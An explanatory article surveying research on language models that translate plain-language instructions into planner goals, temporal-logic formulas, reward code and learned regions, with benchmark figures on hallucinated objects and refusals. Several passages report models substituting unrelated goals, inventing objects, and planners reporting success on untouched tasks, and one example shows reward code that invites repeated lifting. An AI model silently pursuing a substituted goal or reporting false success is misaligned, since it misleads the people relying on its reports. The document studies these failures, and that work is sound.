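# Risks of Using Language Models to Translate Instructions into Agent Goals

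## How a language model comes between an instruction and an agent

Most robots and planning programs cannot act on a sentence of English. An automated planner needs a goal in a formal language, and an agent that learns by trial and error needs a rule that scores its behaviour. For decades programmers wrote these by hand. Since the early 2020s researchers have increasingly used large language models to write them, so that someone with no training in logic can instruct a machine in ordinary language. The risk is that the model mistranslates the request and the machine competently carries out a slightly different task from the one the person had in mind.

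The *translator* is the language model that turns the instruction into a form the agent can use. That form, whether a logical formula or code, is the *target representation*. The *executor* is the planner, learned policy or controller that acts on it. *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar A.R. and colleagues, 2025) implements the whole chain on a wheeled robot. A person speaks, a language model produces a formula, and a motion planner combines the formula with a map that records each object's category. The robot then drives to fetch an umbrella, bring it to a backpack and finish at a microwave oven.

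A language model can also choose the actions itself, without first translating the instruction into a formal goal for a planner. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) points out an advantage of translating first, which is that a traditional planner guarantees that its plan solves the problem it was given. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that separating the two steps also lets a user trace a fault to the translation or to the planning. But the planner cannot guarantee that the goal matches what the person said, because it receives only the goal and not the original instruction.

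### Before language models

The idea of translating instructions into a form an agent can execute is much older than language models. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, described SHRDLU, a program that moved toy blocks around a simulated table in response to typed English. Winograd supplied a grammar, a dictionary of about 200 words and a complete model of the scene. Given "Pick up the red ball", the program identified which object the phrase referred to and produced `(#PICKUP :B7)`, which its reasoning system could run directly. SHRDLU already had a translator and an executor, but its translator used hand-written rules instead of a language model.

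SHRDLU also stopped when it could not determine what its input meant. When told to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene with three of them, it replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. When a user typed "steeple", it interrupted to say that it did not know the word. It prompted the user to choose between two readings of "on top of" (directly on the surface, or anywhere above).

Hand-written rules worked poorly outside the blocks world. *Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026), a thesis on steering robots by language, describes the next systems, which learned the link between words and actions from paired examples. One drove a robotic forklift and could follow "Put the tire pallet on the truck". These systems handled far more commands than hand-written rules had, but they still struggled with new wording or a new setting. Meanwhile, many robots ran on a fixed library of labelled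 skills. According to *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024), language models changed this because they accept instructions in any wording, with no set format or grammar.

SHRDLU stopped at an unfamiliar word, whereas a language model will produce an output for almost any input unless its prompt discourages this. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) describes this problem in a translator built for video game testers. With an early version of the prompt, models often wrote formal goals for requests that the planner's vocabulary could not express, so the researchers had to add a list of reasons for declining.

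### One instruction in four forms

Sundarsingh and colleagues give the example instruction "pick up the red box and place it in storage". Their robot has three skills: moving to a place, picking something up and putting something down.

**A temporal logic formula.** Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its formulas combine propositions, such as "the robot is in storage", which are true or false at each moment, with operators that specify when they hold. G φ means that φ *always* holds from now on. F φ means that φ *eventually* holds, now or later. φ U ψ means that φ holds *until* ψ does, and that ψ does hold at some point. For example, G ¬collision requires that collisions never happen, and F storage requires the robot to be in storage at some point.

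For the red box, Sundarsingh and colleagues give the formula

F (p_red_box ∧ F (storage ∧ pd))

where p_red_box is true when the robot has picked up the red box, storage is true when the robot is in the storage area, and pd is true when it has put down what it was carrying. The inner F sits inside the outer one, and this fixes the order: first the box, then the delivery. An executor can turn such a formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of progress ("nothing done yet", "box picked up", "finished"). In the system that Rabiei and colleagues built, the motion planner searches for the cheapest collision-free path that brings the automaton to its final state.

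The red-box formula permits slightly more than the sentence does, because pd doesn't specify which object is put down. A robot could pick up the red box, leave it in the corridor, then fetch a blue one and put that down in storage, and the formula would still be true. The formula F (p_red_box ∧ (holding_red U (storage ∧ pd))) rules this out by using the until operator to require the robot to hold the red box right up to the delivery. A planner looking for the shortest route would hardly ever make the swap, so the difference seldom matters, but it shows how easily a formula that looks right can allow behaviour nobody wanted.

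**A planning goal.** The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) splits a problem into two files. The domain file contains the general rules: the types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions, each with preconditions and effects. Picking up a box might require that the robot is beside it with an empty gripper, and have the effect that the robot is holding it. The problem file describes one situation through its objects, the facts true at the start and the goal. For the red box the goal could be as short as

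`(:goal (in red_box storage))`

and the planner then searches for a sequence of actions that makes this true. The picking up has vanished from the goal, since a goal of this kind describes only how things must stand at the end. If the domain also contains a "push" action, the planner may shove the box across the floor. Whether that counts as obeying depends on why the person said "pick up".

The translator does not have to write both files. In Balyo and colleagues' system, an expert writes the domain once, software reads the starting facts from the game, and the language model supplies only the goal. Its prompt contains the domain, a list of objects with their types, and the tester's sentence. An earlier version included the whole problem file, but the researchers cut it down because accuracy fell when the file was large. As a result, the prompt gives the model the objects' names and types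 but not their locations.

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. The **reward function** is the code that computes the number. Hunt and colleagues describe systems in which a person states the desired behaviour in plain language and a language model writes this code. For the red box, the code might give 10 points once, when the box is in storage and the gripper is open, and deduct 0.01 points per time step to discourage delay. An agent that begins by moving at random may never earn those 10 points, so a designer would probably add a smaller reward for an earlier step, such as 1 point the first time the gripper lifts the box.

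**A sequence of learned regions.** Some agents divide up their world for themselves. *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions* (Ma, Nguyen and Xu, 2025) uses STAR, a reinforcement learning algorithm that groups situations into regions according to what the agent can reach from them. Its top layer selects a region, its middle layer selects a concrete subgoal that helps the agent get there, and its bottom layer learns the movements. The regions have numbers but no names. In a simulated maze, one instruction told the robot to head east as far as it could, go north beyond the wall and then follow the corridor west to its end. The language model had to translate this into the route 5 → 11 → 2 → 3 → 4.

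Suppose a warehouse robot has learned regions of this sort. It starts in region 1, and there is a corridor in region 6, the red box in region 4 and storage in region 9. The instruction would become 1 → 6 → 4 → 6 → 9. This route gives only the order of the visits, so the lower layers would have to grip and release the box correctly without help from the translator.

### Well-formed, executable and faithful

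An output is *well-formed* if it obeys the syntax of the target representation, so a formula with a missing parenthesis is not well-formed. It is *executable* if the executor can find a plan or learn a policy for it. A goal that places the red box in storage and in the loading bay at the same time is well-formed but not executable, because no plan can achieve it. An output is *faithful* if it is satisfied by the behaviour the person meant and by no other. For the same distinctions, Zuo and colleagues use the terms parseable, solvable and semantically correct, and *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) uses parsable, solvable and equivalent.

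Software can check syntax instantly, and running the planner will often show whether a plan exists. Faithfulness is harder to check because the translation has to be compared with what the person meant. A successful plan doesn't show that the translation is faithful. Zuo and colleagues point out that a model can write valid PDDL that has nothing to do with the request, and a planner will still solve it. Each output below is well-formed and executable but fails to capture the red-box instruction.

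| Target representation | Unfaithful output | Behaviour it allows or encourages |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formula | F p_red_box ∧ F (storage ∧ pd) | A robot that starts out carrying a blue box leaves it in storage, then picks up the red box and stops |
| PDDL goal | `(:goal (and (holding red_box) (robot-at storage)))` | The robot stands in storage with the box still in its gripper |
| Reward function | 1 point every time the gripper lifts the box, 10 points once for delivery | The agent lifts and drops the box over and over |
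| Learned regions | 1 → 6 → 9 → 6 → 4 | The agent visits storage first and ends up beside the box |

The formula in the first row would be a correct translation of a different sentence. Rabiei and colleagues give their model this pattern as the right answer for "Reach object_2 and object_1", where the order is free. English speakers use "and" whether or not the order matters, so the listener has to work out which is meant.

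A translation can also be unfaithful by requiring more than the instruction does. Sundarsingh and colleagues call a formula equivalent to an instruction if every plan that satisfies the formula satisfies the instruction, and every plan that satisfies the instruction satisfies the formula. A formula that also sends the robot past the loading bay fails the second condition. Every plan it accepts gets the red box into storage, but it rules out many other plans that would work, and when the bay is closed it rules out all of them. A faithful translation may be impossible to carry out. If the storage door is locked and the robot cannot open it, the correct goal has no plan, and the search for one should fail.

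### Two kinds of wrong translation

A *hallucinated mapping* includes objects, states or abilities that do not exist in the agent's world. For example, the translator might tell the robot to load the red box onto a trolley when there is no trolley. A *wrong mapping* uses only real elements but means something different from the instruction, such as when the translator names the blue box instead of the red one. Every row of the table above is also an example of a wrong mapping.

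Hallucinated names and wrong mappings tend to be discovered at different points. A planner that receives the name of an undeclared object will normally reject the file, and reward code that reads a missing variable will crash. A wrong mapping causes no such error, so the executor can keep running. How early a hallucinated name is discovered depends on what information the translator receives. Rabiei and colleagues give their model a list of the object categories on the map and have it rewrite the instruction with those labels before it produces any logic. Sundarsingh and colleagues give their translator the instruction and the robot's skills but no list of what is in the building, so it makes up its propositions from the words of the instruction. The user doesn't have to describe each new site, but *grounding*, which means linking "red box" to an actual red box, has to happen outside the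 translator.

Either kind of error can give the executor a *misaligned goal*, meaning one that differs from what the person wanted. The term implies nothing about motives, since the executor may be an ordinary planner doing exactly what its input specifies.

### Why a better executor does not help

A little probability shows how much rides on the translator. Let p be the chance that the translation is faithful, and e the chance that the executor succeeds when it is. Let l be the chance that the agent does the right thing by luck after an unfaithful translation. The translation is either faithful or it isn't, so

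P(intended behaviour) = p·e + (1 − p)·l

The test by Balyo and colleagues gives a plausible figure for p. They gave six models 90 plain-language goals, more than half of them written by people who had never used PDDL. Half of the 90 could not be expressed in the domain provided, and the correct response to those was to decline. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 96% right. That number is not quite p, because it counts declining as success, but the error counts imply that the model translated 43 of the 45 expressible goals correctly, which is also about 0.96. With so few goals, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.99, and newer models may well do better.

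With p = 0.96, a very reliable executor (e = 0.99) and no luck (l = 0), the chance of success is 0.96 × 0.99, or about 0.95. The translator accounts for four fifths of the roughly 5% of instructions that go wrong. A perfect executor would raise the chance of success only to 0.96, because e multiplies only the cases in which the goal was right. In the other 4%, a better executor reaches the wrong goal more reliably. Over twenty independent instructions, the chance of getting every one right is about 36% with the original executor, 44% with a perfect executor, and 82% with a perfect translator and the original executor.

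The luck term l is not always zero. If a robot is given the unordered formula from the table but starts empty-handed, with the red box as the only thing to carry, its shortest plan is to pick up the box and deliver it, so l is close to 1. If the translator wrote "blue box" instead, l is 0 however the room is arranged. Luck therefore depends on both the error and the surroundings, and a translator that seems fine in a tidy test room may have succeeded by luck.

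The formula also gives all failures equal weight, although some are harder to notice than others. When a planner rejects a goal because it includes a trolley that doesn't exist, the robot stays where it is and someone has to rephrase the request. When the goal names the blue box by mistake, the robot delivers that box and reports success.

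## Translating instructions into symbols an agent has learned for itself

A programmer who writes a planning domain picks names that people already understand, such as "storage". An agent that learns its own regions, as STAR does, has only numbers for them. The translator has to match a person's words to distinctions that are useful for moving around, which people may not normally put into words.

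### How STAR forms its regions

Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2024), in *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation*, built STAR for tasks that are too long to learn as a single chain of movements. STAR has three layers. The top layer picks a new region every k steps, and the lower two act more often. They tested STAR on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

Training begins with a few large regions. After each episode (one attempt at the task), STAR goes through the regions that the top layer chose, in order. For each consecutive pair A and B, it checks whether the robot can get to B from everywhere in A. Let R(A, B) be the set of states in which the robot ends up if it starts anywhere in A and heads for B for k steps. Region A stays whole if

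R(A, B) ⊆ B

which means that every starting point in A leads into B. If some starting points lead there and others don't, STAR cuts A in two and repeats the check on each piece. It cannot try every starting point, so it trains a neural network to predict where the robot will be after k steps. A verification tool then calculates limits on those predictions for the whole region at once.

*Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2023) illustrates the split with GARA, the forerunner of STAR. An agent in a maze heads right from a large region toward a target region. It reaches the target if it starts in the upper part of the large region, but ends up somewhere else if it starts in the lower part, so GARA splits the large region into an upper and a lower piece.

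This procedure does not depend on how people describe places. The regions are rectangular boxes, and a boundary can run across the middle of an open corridor. STAR also makes its regions smallest around bottlenecks, so a corner that a person would call one place may be split into several regions.

The splits also keep changing the vocabulary. The route 5 → 11 → 2 → 3 → 4, given earlier as a translation, comes from an early stage of training in the maze. In Ma and colleagues' list of neighbouring regions for the final stage, region 11 no longer touches region 2, and region 2 no longer touches region 3, so the route doesn't exist. A translation saved early in training would be useless later, and the translator needs a new map whenever the regions change.

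### How Ma, Nguyen and Xu tested the translation

Nguyen et al., in *LLM to Bridge Human Instructions with a Dynamic Symbolic Representation*, had already combined a language model with STAR to help with its planning. Ma and colleagues studied the translation step alone, using two of the Ant tasks. In Ant Maze, the robot follows a ⊃-shaped corridor from the bottom left to the top left. In Ant Fall, it starts on a raised platform, separated from the goal by a pit, and must push a block into the pit and walk across.

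They saved four partitions (sets of regions) from each task. Partition I is the one STAR starts with, II comes from before the robot had made much progress, III from when its performance began to improve, and IV from the end of training, when Ant Maze had 23 regions and Ant Fall had 25.

The prompt gave the language model the robot's current region, the goal region, a list of which regions touch, and a map made of region numbers, with letters for walls, the robot and the goal. The instruction and four suggested reasoning steps followed. The last step was to check that the robot could move directly from each region to the next and correct the route if it couldn't.

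Experts wrote reference routes, and the researchers scored each of the model's routes against them with G-BLEU, a measure Google developed for machine translation. It counts runs of one to four consecutive regions (n-grams). Precision is the share of runs in the model's route that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of runs in the reference that also appear in the model's route. G-BLEU is the smaller of the two, so a perfect match scores 1.

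The score can fail to distinguish an impossible route from a harmless detour. As an invented example, suppose the reference is 5-11-2-3-4, regions 2 and 4 do not touch, and region 12 touches both 11 and 2. The route 5-11-2-4 is then impossible because it jumps from 2 to 4, but 5-11-12-2-3-4 is a harmless detour.

| Runs shared with the reference | Impossible route 5-11-2-4 | Detour 5-11-12-2-3-4 |
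|---|---|---|
| Single regions | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| Pairs | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Triples | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Runs of four | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Precision | 7/10 = 0.70 | 9/18 = 0.50 |
| Recall (the reference has 14 runs) | 7/14 = 0.50 | 9/14 = 0.64 |
| G-BLEU | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both routes score 0.5, although only one can get the robot to its goal. Ma and colleagues did not measure how often the robot completed the task, because the work on STAR had already assessed its navigation. Their scores therefore measure how closely the routes resemble the experts' routes, not how many would have worked.

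### Scores on coarse and fine partitions

In the first experiment, four models translated one instruction per task, with four runs for each partition.

| Partition | GPT o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ant Maze II | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Ant Maze III | 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Ant Maze IV | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Ant Fall I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
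| Ant Fall II | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Ant Fall III | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Ant Fall IV | 0.86 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |

Every model scored perfectly on the coarsest partition, which leaves little room for error. In Ant Maze, scores on the finest partition were slightly lower for o3-mini and Grok and much lower for Claude. Ma and colleagues call the translations generally successful and say every score was above 0.5, but Claude scored 0.34.

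Longer routes alone do not explain the drop. One wrong region in the middle of a five-region route lowers the score to 0.43, but the same mistake in a nine-region route lowers it only to 0.67. A bigger problem is that fine partitions allow more than one good route. The adjacency list for Maze IV contains twelve equally short routes from start to goal, each nine regions long. Each route is scored against the reference it matches best, so a good route scores lower if the experts left it out of the references.

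Any two of the twelve routes share their first region and last five, which is enough for a score of 0.5. If the reference was one of the twelve, Claude's average of 0.34 means at least some of its answers were longer routes or mistakes. The other three models averaged between 0.65 and 0.89, so all of their routes might have worked.

The researchers then used only o3-mini. One person wrote 11 versions of the instruction for each task, and the model translated each version ten times for every partition. In Ant Maze, scores again fell slightly as the regions got smaller. In the part of Ant Fall before the robot reaches the block, scores dipped on Partition II and then recovered or levelled off. Partition II has one large region at the bottom left and several small ones at the bottom right, so "go east" does not specify which small region comes next. Partition III also divides the left side,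 which makes the match clearer. More regions can therefore make translation easier if they are in the right places.

Next, 11 people wrote their own instructions. Most were researchers in the same laboratory, but none knew about STAR or hierarchical reinforcement learning. They saw the layout of the regions and described the same general route (right, then up, then left) separately for each partition. Scores varied more from writer to writer, but the trends were similar.

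### What goes wrong after the block moves

In the second half of Ant Fall, once the robot has reached the block, o3-mini scored poorly on Partitions II, III and IV. Ma and colleagues think this is because the language model does not account for how pushing the block has changed the environment. But the target representation may also be partly responsible.

In Ant Fall, STAR builds its regions from only the robot's x, y and z coordinates, which Zadem and colleagues selected for it. Because the block's position isn't included, no region stands for "the block is in the pit", and a list of regions cannot include an order to push. The translator can only name the places where the robot would be while pushing, and the lower layers have to work out how to push the block. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the general requirement that an agent's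 internal state preserve the distinctions language can refer to, including objects and the relations between them. STAR's regions don't meet this requirement for instructions that mention the block.

The prompt has a related gap. In the adjacency list for the final Ant Fall partition, no region on the starting side touches any region on the goal side. The prompt explains in words that the block can bridge the pit, but a model that strictly follows the last reasoning step and checks every move against the list will reject every route across the pit. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok both scored 1 on this partition in the first experiment, so the gap doesn't make every model fail. A fairer test would supply a second adjacency list for after the agent pushes the block.

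### Do the models rely on surface patterns?

Ma and colleagues also tested instructions on partitions other than the ones they were written for. Instructions for the coarsest partition scored higher on the finer partitions than the instructions people had written for those partitions. Instructions for the finest partition did only moderately well on it, and they did no worse on Partitions II and III than the instructions written for those two. If the models really connected words to regions, an instruction should have worked best on the partition its writer was looking at. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface patterns and do not reliably connect words to regions.

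The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because only three of the 11 writers mentioned the regions explicitly. An instruction like "go right until you are past the wall" is equally correct for all four partitions, so moving it to another partition creates no mismatch for the model to detect. The three writers who did mention regions are more informative. One of them wrote "Move right across three regions, then move up across five regions", and those counts are wrong for a partition with fewer regions. Even for these writers, scores did not depend on whether instruction and partition matched, which suggests that the model made little use of the counts.

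A second explanation is that the model hardly needed the instruction. The prompt already contained the start, the goal and the list of neighbours, and the maze has only one way round, so a model could ignore the instruction and find a path using the list. Its scores would then stay much the same when the researchers swapped the instructions, even though it was making full use of the regions rather than relying on surface patterns. Running the prompt with no instruction would help to distinguish the two explanations, as would giving an instruction to do something unusual, such as visiting a far corner before going to the goal.

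Either explanation would be a worry in a real robot. Suppose a person tells a warehouse robot to take the long way round because the floor is wet. A translator that mostly works out the obvious route will send the robot across the wet floor. Tests in which the obvious route is always correct cannot detect this wrong mapping.

Much newer models have superseded all four tested, and no one appears to have repeated the study with them. Finding a path through 23 listed regions is probably easy for current models, so the maze scores are likely out of date. But a better model would still have no region for the block's position.

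### Learning the link between words and goals

Ma and colleagues had to describe the regions to the language model in text. Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) instead trained a network to connect instructions with goals in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*. Their agent, DECSTR, uses a simulated robot arm to move three blocks, and it first practises without instructions. Each of its goals consists of nine yes-or-no facts: whether each pair of blocks is close together, and whether each block is above each of the others. The researchers then trained the network, a goal generator, on descriptions of the agent's attempts, such as "get red above green". The generator takes an instruction and the current arrangement of the blocks and proposes a new arrangement.

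They measured faithfulness in two ways. Across five tests, between 93% and 99% of the proposed arrangements satisfied the instruction. Repeated sampling found at least 90% of the arrangements that would have satisfied it. Performance stayed high on sentences that were not in the training data.

When the researchers replaced the nine facts with target coordinates for the blocks, the share of correct proposals fell to between 39% and 78% on familiar sentences, and to zero on new ones. This comparison covers only one kind of generator, but it suggests that new sentences are much easier to translate when the parts of a goal correspond to the meanings of words. DECSTR had this advantage because its designers built in "close" and "above". It only learned how to bring about these relations, whereas STAR has to find its own regions.

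*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes LAGO, a system that uses latent states instead of a list of facts. A latent state is an array of numbers that a neural network computes from a camera image. LAGO receives the instruction, the current image and a fraction such as 0.4, and predicts the latent state 40% of the way through the task. Five such predictions guide a planner. LAGO repeats them at every step the agent takes, so it has a chance to correct an early mistake.

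In Kingdom, a grid world with deadly water, LAGO succeeded on 84% of ten-step routes, compared with 30% for a policy that directly imitated the demonstrations. The researchers then gave the same planner correct subgoals, computed from the true shortest path. This helped little on short routes but more on routes of ten steps or longer, so they identify the quality of the subgoals as the main bottleneck at the longest distances. But even with correct subgoals, which a perfect translator would provide, the planner succeeded on only 76% of 14-step routes and 39% of 18-step routes.

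An agent can also start from a model that already connects language with images. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing network that measures how well a text describes a video clip. It adds a second network that predicts, in the first network's encoding, how the clip would continue for each movement the robot might make. The robot then carries out the movement whose predicted result best matches the instruction. On 288 simulated tasks with unfamiliar pictures and wording, the method succeeded 87% of the time.

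Ten vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, averaged 22% on those tasks after training on the same demonstrations, compared with 90% on the training tasks. They still picked up and put down objects flawlessly, but they chose the wrong cube or the wrong destination.

The Grounded World Model depends heavily on its borrowed network. When Li and colleagues replaced the predicted future with the real one, the success rate rose to 93%. With a smaller version of the borrowed network, the success rate was only 33%, even with real futures. Most of those failures must therefore have come from errors in matching words to outcomes.

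*Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) translates in the opposite direction. Its algorithm, Somniloquy, learns to describe an agent's imagined future in words, then rewards the agent for reaching an imagined state whose description contains the requested phrase. In a small grid world, agents trained this way always reached all four objects the researchers named. In more complex settings, some descriptions did not match what happened, and the researchers could not tell whether the agent had predicted the future incorrectly or the translator had misdescribed a correct prediction.

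These approaches differ most in where the connection between words and goals comes from.

| Work | Form of the goal | What connects it to language |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | List of learned regions | A text map and adjacency list in the prompt, with no extra training |
| Akakzia and colleagues | Nine built-in facts about blocks | 5,000 attempts with descriptions |
| Barbeau and colleagues | Five predicted latent states | 10,000 expert demonstrations with instructions |
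| Li and colleagues | Closest match among imagined futures | A pretrained video-language network, with no new language labels |
| Barker and Leonetti | Imagined states with the right description | A program that describes the agent's experience during training |

These systems also behave differently when an instruction has no counterpart among the agent's goals. If someone asks a Somniloquy agent for something its describing program has no words for, the phrase should never appear in the program's descriptions and the agent should earn no reward, so the failure is easy to see. LAGO will still predict five subgoals, and the Grounded World Model will still choose the closest match among the available movements, even if none of them does what the person asked.

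## Invented objects and tasks that cannot be done

A language model that writes formulas or planning goals could, unlike LAGO, say that a task is impossible, but it often writes a goal anyway. One reason is that PDDL has no expression meaning "this request makes no sense here", so a prompt that asks only for a goal leaves no room for a refusal. Training may also contribute. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) suspect in *MIRAGE-Bench* that training on open-ended conversation encourages models to fill gaps with guesses.

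An empty goal is a poor substitute for a refusal. The goal `(:goal (and))` lists no conditions, so it is already true in every situation. A planner solves it with an empty plan and may report success on a task the robot never started.

### Defining and counting hallucinations

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested translators for household robots in two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The translator receives a task description and a text list of the objects in the scene, with each object's current and possible states. It then writes conditions that require an object to be in some state (the washing machine is on) or two objects to stand in some relation (the soap is inside the washing machine).

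Let x be the task and scene together, y the translator's output, O the set of objects in the scene and S the set of possible states. Then

H(x, y) = 1 if y mentions an object outside O or a state outside S, and 0 otherwise.

This is a hallucinated mapping, limited to objects and states. S contains the states of all objects, so the formula as written would accept a "folded" washing machine because clothes can be folded. Elsewhere, Chakraborty and colleagues describe a stricter test that checks each state against the list for its object. Neither version checks whether the goal matches the instruction.

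H gives a yes or no for each output. To compare models, the researchers calculate a rate, separately for objects and for states:

C = hallucinated items mentioned / all items mentioned

A goal that mentions the red box, storage and a non-existent trolley scores 1/3 for objects. A longer goal with the same trolley and five more real objects scores 1/8, although a planner would reject both. Because the score depends on length, the researchers also report what share of the objects they know to be absent appears in the output.

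### What happens when task and scene disagree

Chakraborty and colleagues took prompts from an existing benchmark and altered them in four ways, which gave 2,574 test prompts.

- They added a distractor to the task, such as a warning not to bump into a printer when the scene has no printer.
- They removed an object that the correct goal needs.
- They renamed objects in the scene with synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket".
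- They swapped the whole scene for an unrelated one, so that task and scene contradicted each other.

Distractors and synonyms leave the task possible. A removal or a contradiction makes it impossible, so the researchers then accept only a refusal or an empty goal as correct.

They tested 12 models, all from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives the object rate C in VirtualHome, as a percentage, for eight of them.

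| Model | Original prompt | Distractor | Removal | Synonyms | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Mistral Large | 1.6 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 15.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
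| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Most models did worst under contradiction, where the scene contains nothing the task needs. Llama-3.3-70B went from 1.5% to 37.6%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most resistant model, went from 0% to 6.0%. On the second measure, 60% of the absent objects appeared in Llama-3.3-70B's goals and 20% in Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

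The synonym errors are less serious than the numbers suggest. A translator that writes "bucket" when the list has "pail" has interpreted the request correctly, and the planner will reject the unknown name before the robot moves. Some distractor errors are similar. One model turned the warning about the printer into a condition that the robot must not touch `printer.n.01_1`, a name with an invented identification number. A robot would always satisfy that condition, but a planner would still reject the goal.

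Rates were generally lower in BEHAVIOR, whose task descriptions are worded almost like the goals. VirtualHome tasks such as "write an email" require the translator to work out which objects matter, so it has more chances to invent one.

Some of the models' written reasoning shows where the process goes wrong. Two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 received a laundry task in a scene with only a table, a cupboard and a plate. Both noted that the washing machine was not on the list, but then reasoned that the task implied one and included it.

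Chakraborty and colleagues also gave three of the smaller models a second try in VirtualHome, with either a general message that the answer was inconsistent with the scene or one that named the invented objects. Naming the objects worked better. With distractors, it cut the share of absent objects in the goals from 61–81% to 0–5%. Under contradiction, 25–42% of the absent objects remained.

A simple program can write that second message just by comparing each name in the goal with the object list. If the list is complete, this check would also stop every invented object before it reached the executor. The harder problem is what the translator writes once it uses only listed names.

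### Goals made entirely of real objects

In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, the task was to turn on the washing machine, and the scene contained a bathroom and a shower. The model wrote a goal to turn on the shower. The shower is in the scene, so H = 0, and a planner would accept the goal. In another example, a model asked to pick up a cat wrote that there was no cat and the request was impossible, then set a goal of picking up some clothes.

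The researchers took the VirtualHome outputs without hallucinations from five of the larger models and counted how many were refusals or empty goals. Under contradiction, these made up 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19% for Llama-3.3-70B and 17% for Mistral Large. The rest were goals that used real objects in some other way. When the researchers removed a single object, no model declined more than about 20% of the time. Some of the goals the models produced in that case may be defensible, since a person who has run out of soap might still want the clothes in the machine.

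A low hallucination rate can therefore hide a high rate of wrong mappings. Rejecting unknown names and asking the model for another attempt could also make matters worse, because the first goal would have failed visibly, whereas the second might be valid but wrong and, for example, run the shower.

### The same failure in software

Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in agents that operate websites and desktop programs. One of their test categories covers goals that look reasonable but cannot be achieved in the environment, such as filling in a field that the page does not have. They ran agents until the problem appeared on the screen, saved that state, and asked each model for its next action. Another model, o4-mini, then judged whether the action was faithful, incomplete or a hallucination.

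The models hallucinated in 35% to 65% of cases with these impossible goals. Typically, an agent that could not find a button assumed it existed and tried to click it. Many of the other responses were incomplete, meaning that the agent kept searching without inventing anything or reporting the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hallucinated in 46% of cases. Assuming an incomplete response earns half marks, its overall score implies that it clearly reported the problem in only about 13% of cases.

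These figures are rough because o4-mini's judgments matched those of human judges on only 76% of a sample. They also cover models from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

### Giving the translator permission to refuse

Balyo and colleagues got much better results with a prompt that lets the translator refuse. The prompt lists four reasons why a goal might be impossible to express: classical planning cannot represent it, the domain lacks the right predicates, the necessary objects are missing, or the request is too ambiguous. If any applies, the translator must begin its reply with "Goal cannot be expressed" and explain why in two or three sentences.

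Staff at the researchers' game-testing company wrote the test goals. Half of the goals cannot be expressed in the domain, which represents only weapons, ammunition and health. These include "jump ten times", "hide under a staircase" and "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun". The last is easy to translate only in part. A goal of eliminating the bot would be valid and contain nothing invented, but it would omit the shotgun, which was presumably the point of the test.

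| Model | Correct | Goals written for the 45 inexpressible requests | Refusals of the 45 expressible requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |
| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |

Every model still wrote a goal for at least two inexpressible requests that it should have declined. This matters more when such requests are common. They made up half of the requests in this test, and about one in twelve of the goals GPT-4.1 wrote answered one of them. If only one request in ten were inexpressible, the same error rates would reduce that share to about one in a hundred.

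The list of reasons reduced the number of unwarranted goals, but Balyo and colleagues give no figures for the earlier prompt. They tested models from mid-2025 and counted any refusal of an inexpressible request as correct without checking the explanation. A tester who receives the wrong explanation may waste time rewording a request that would fail however it was worded.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) similarly prompts its translator to return "UNSUPPORTED" if the available objects and predicates cannot express the goal. The researchers switched the translator off in their user study, so it provides no evidence of how well this works.

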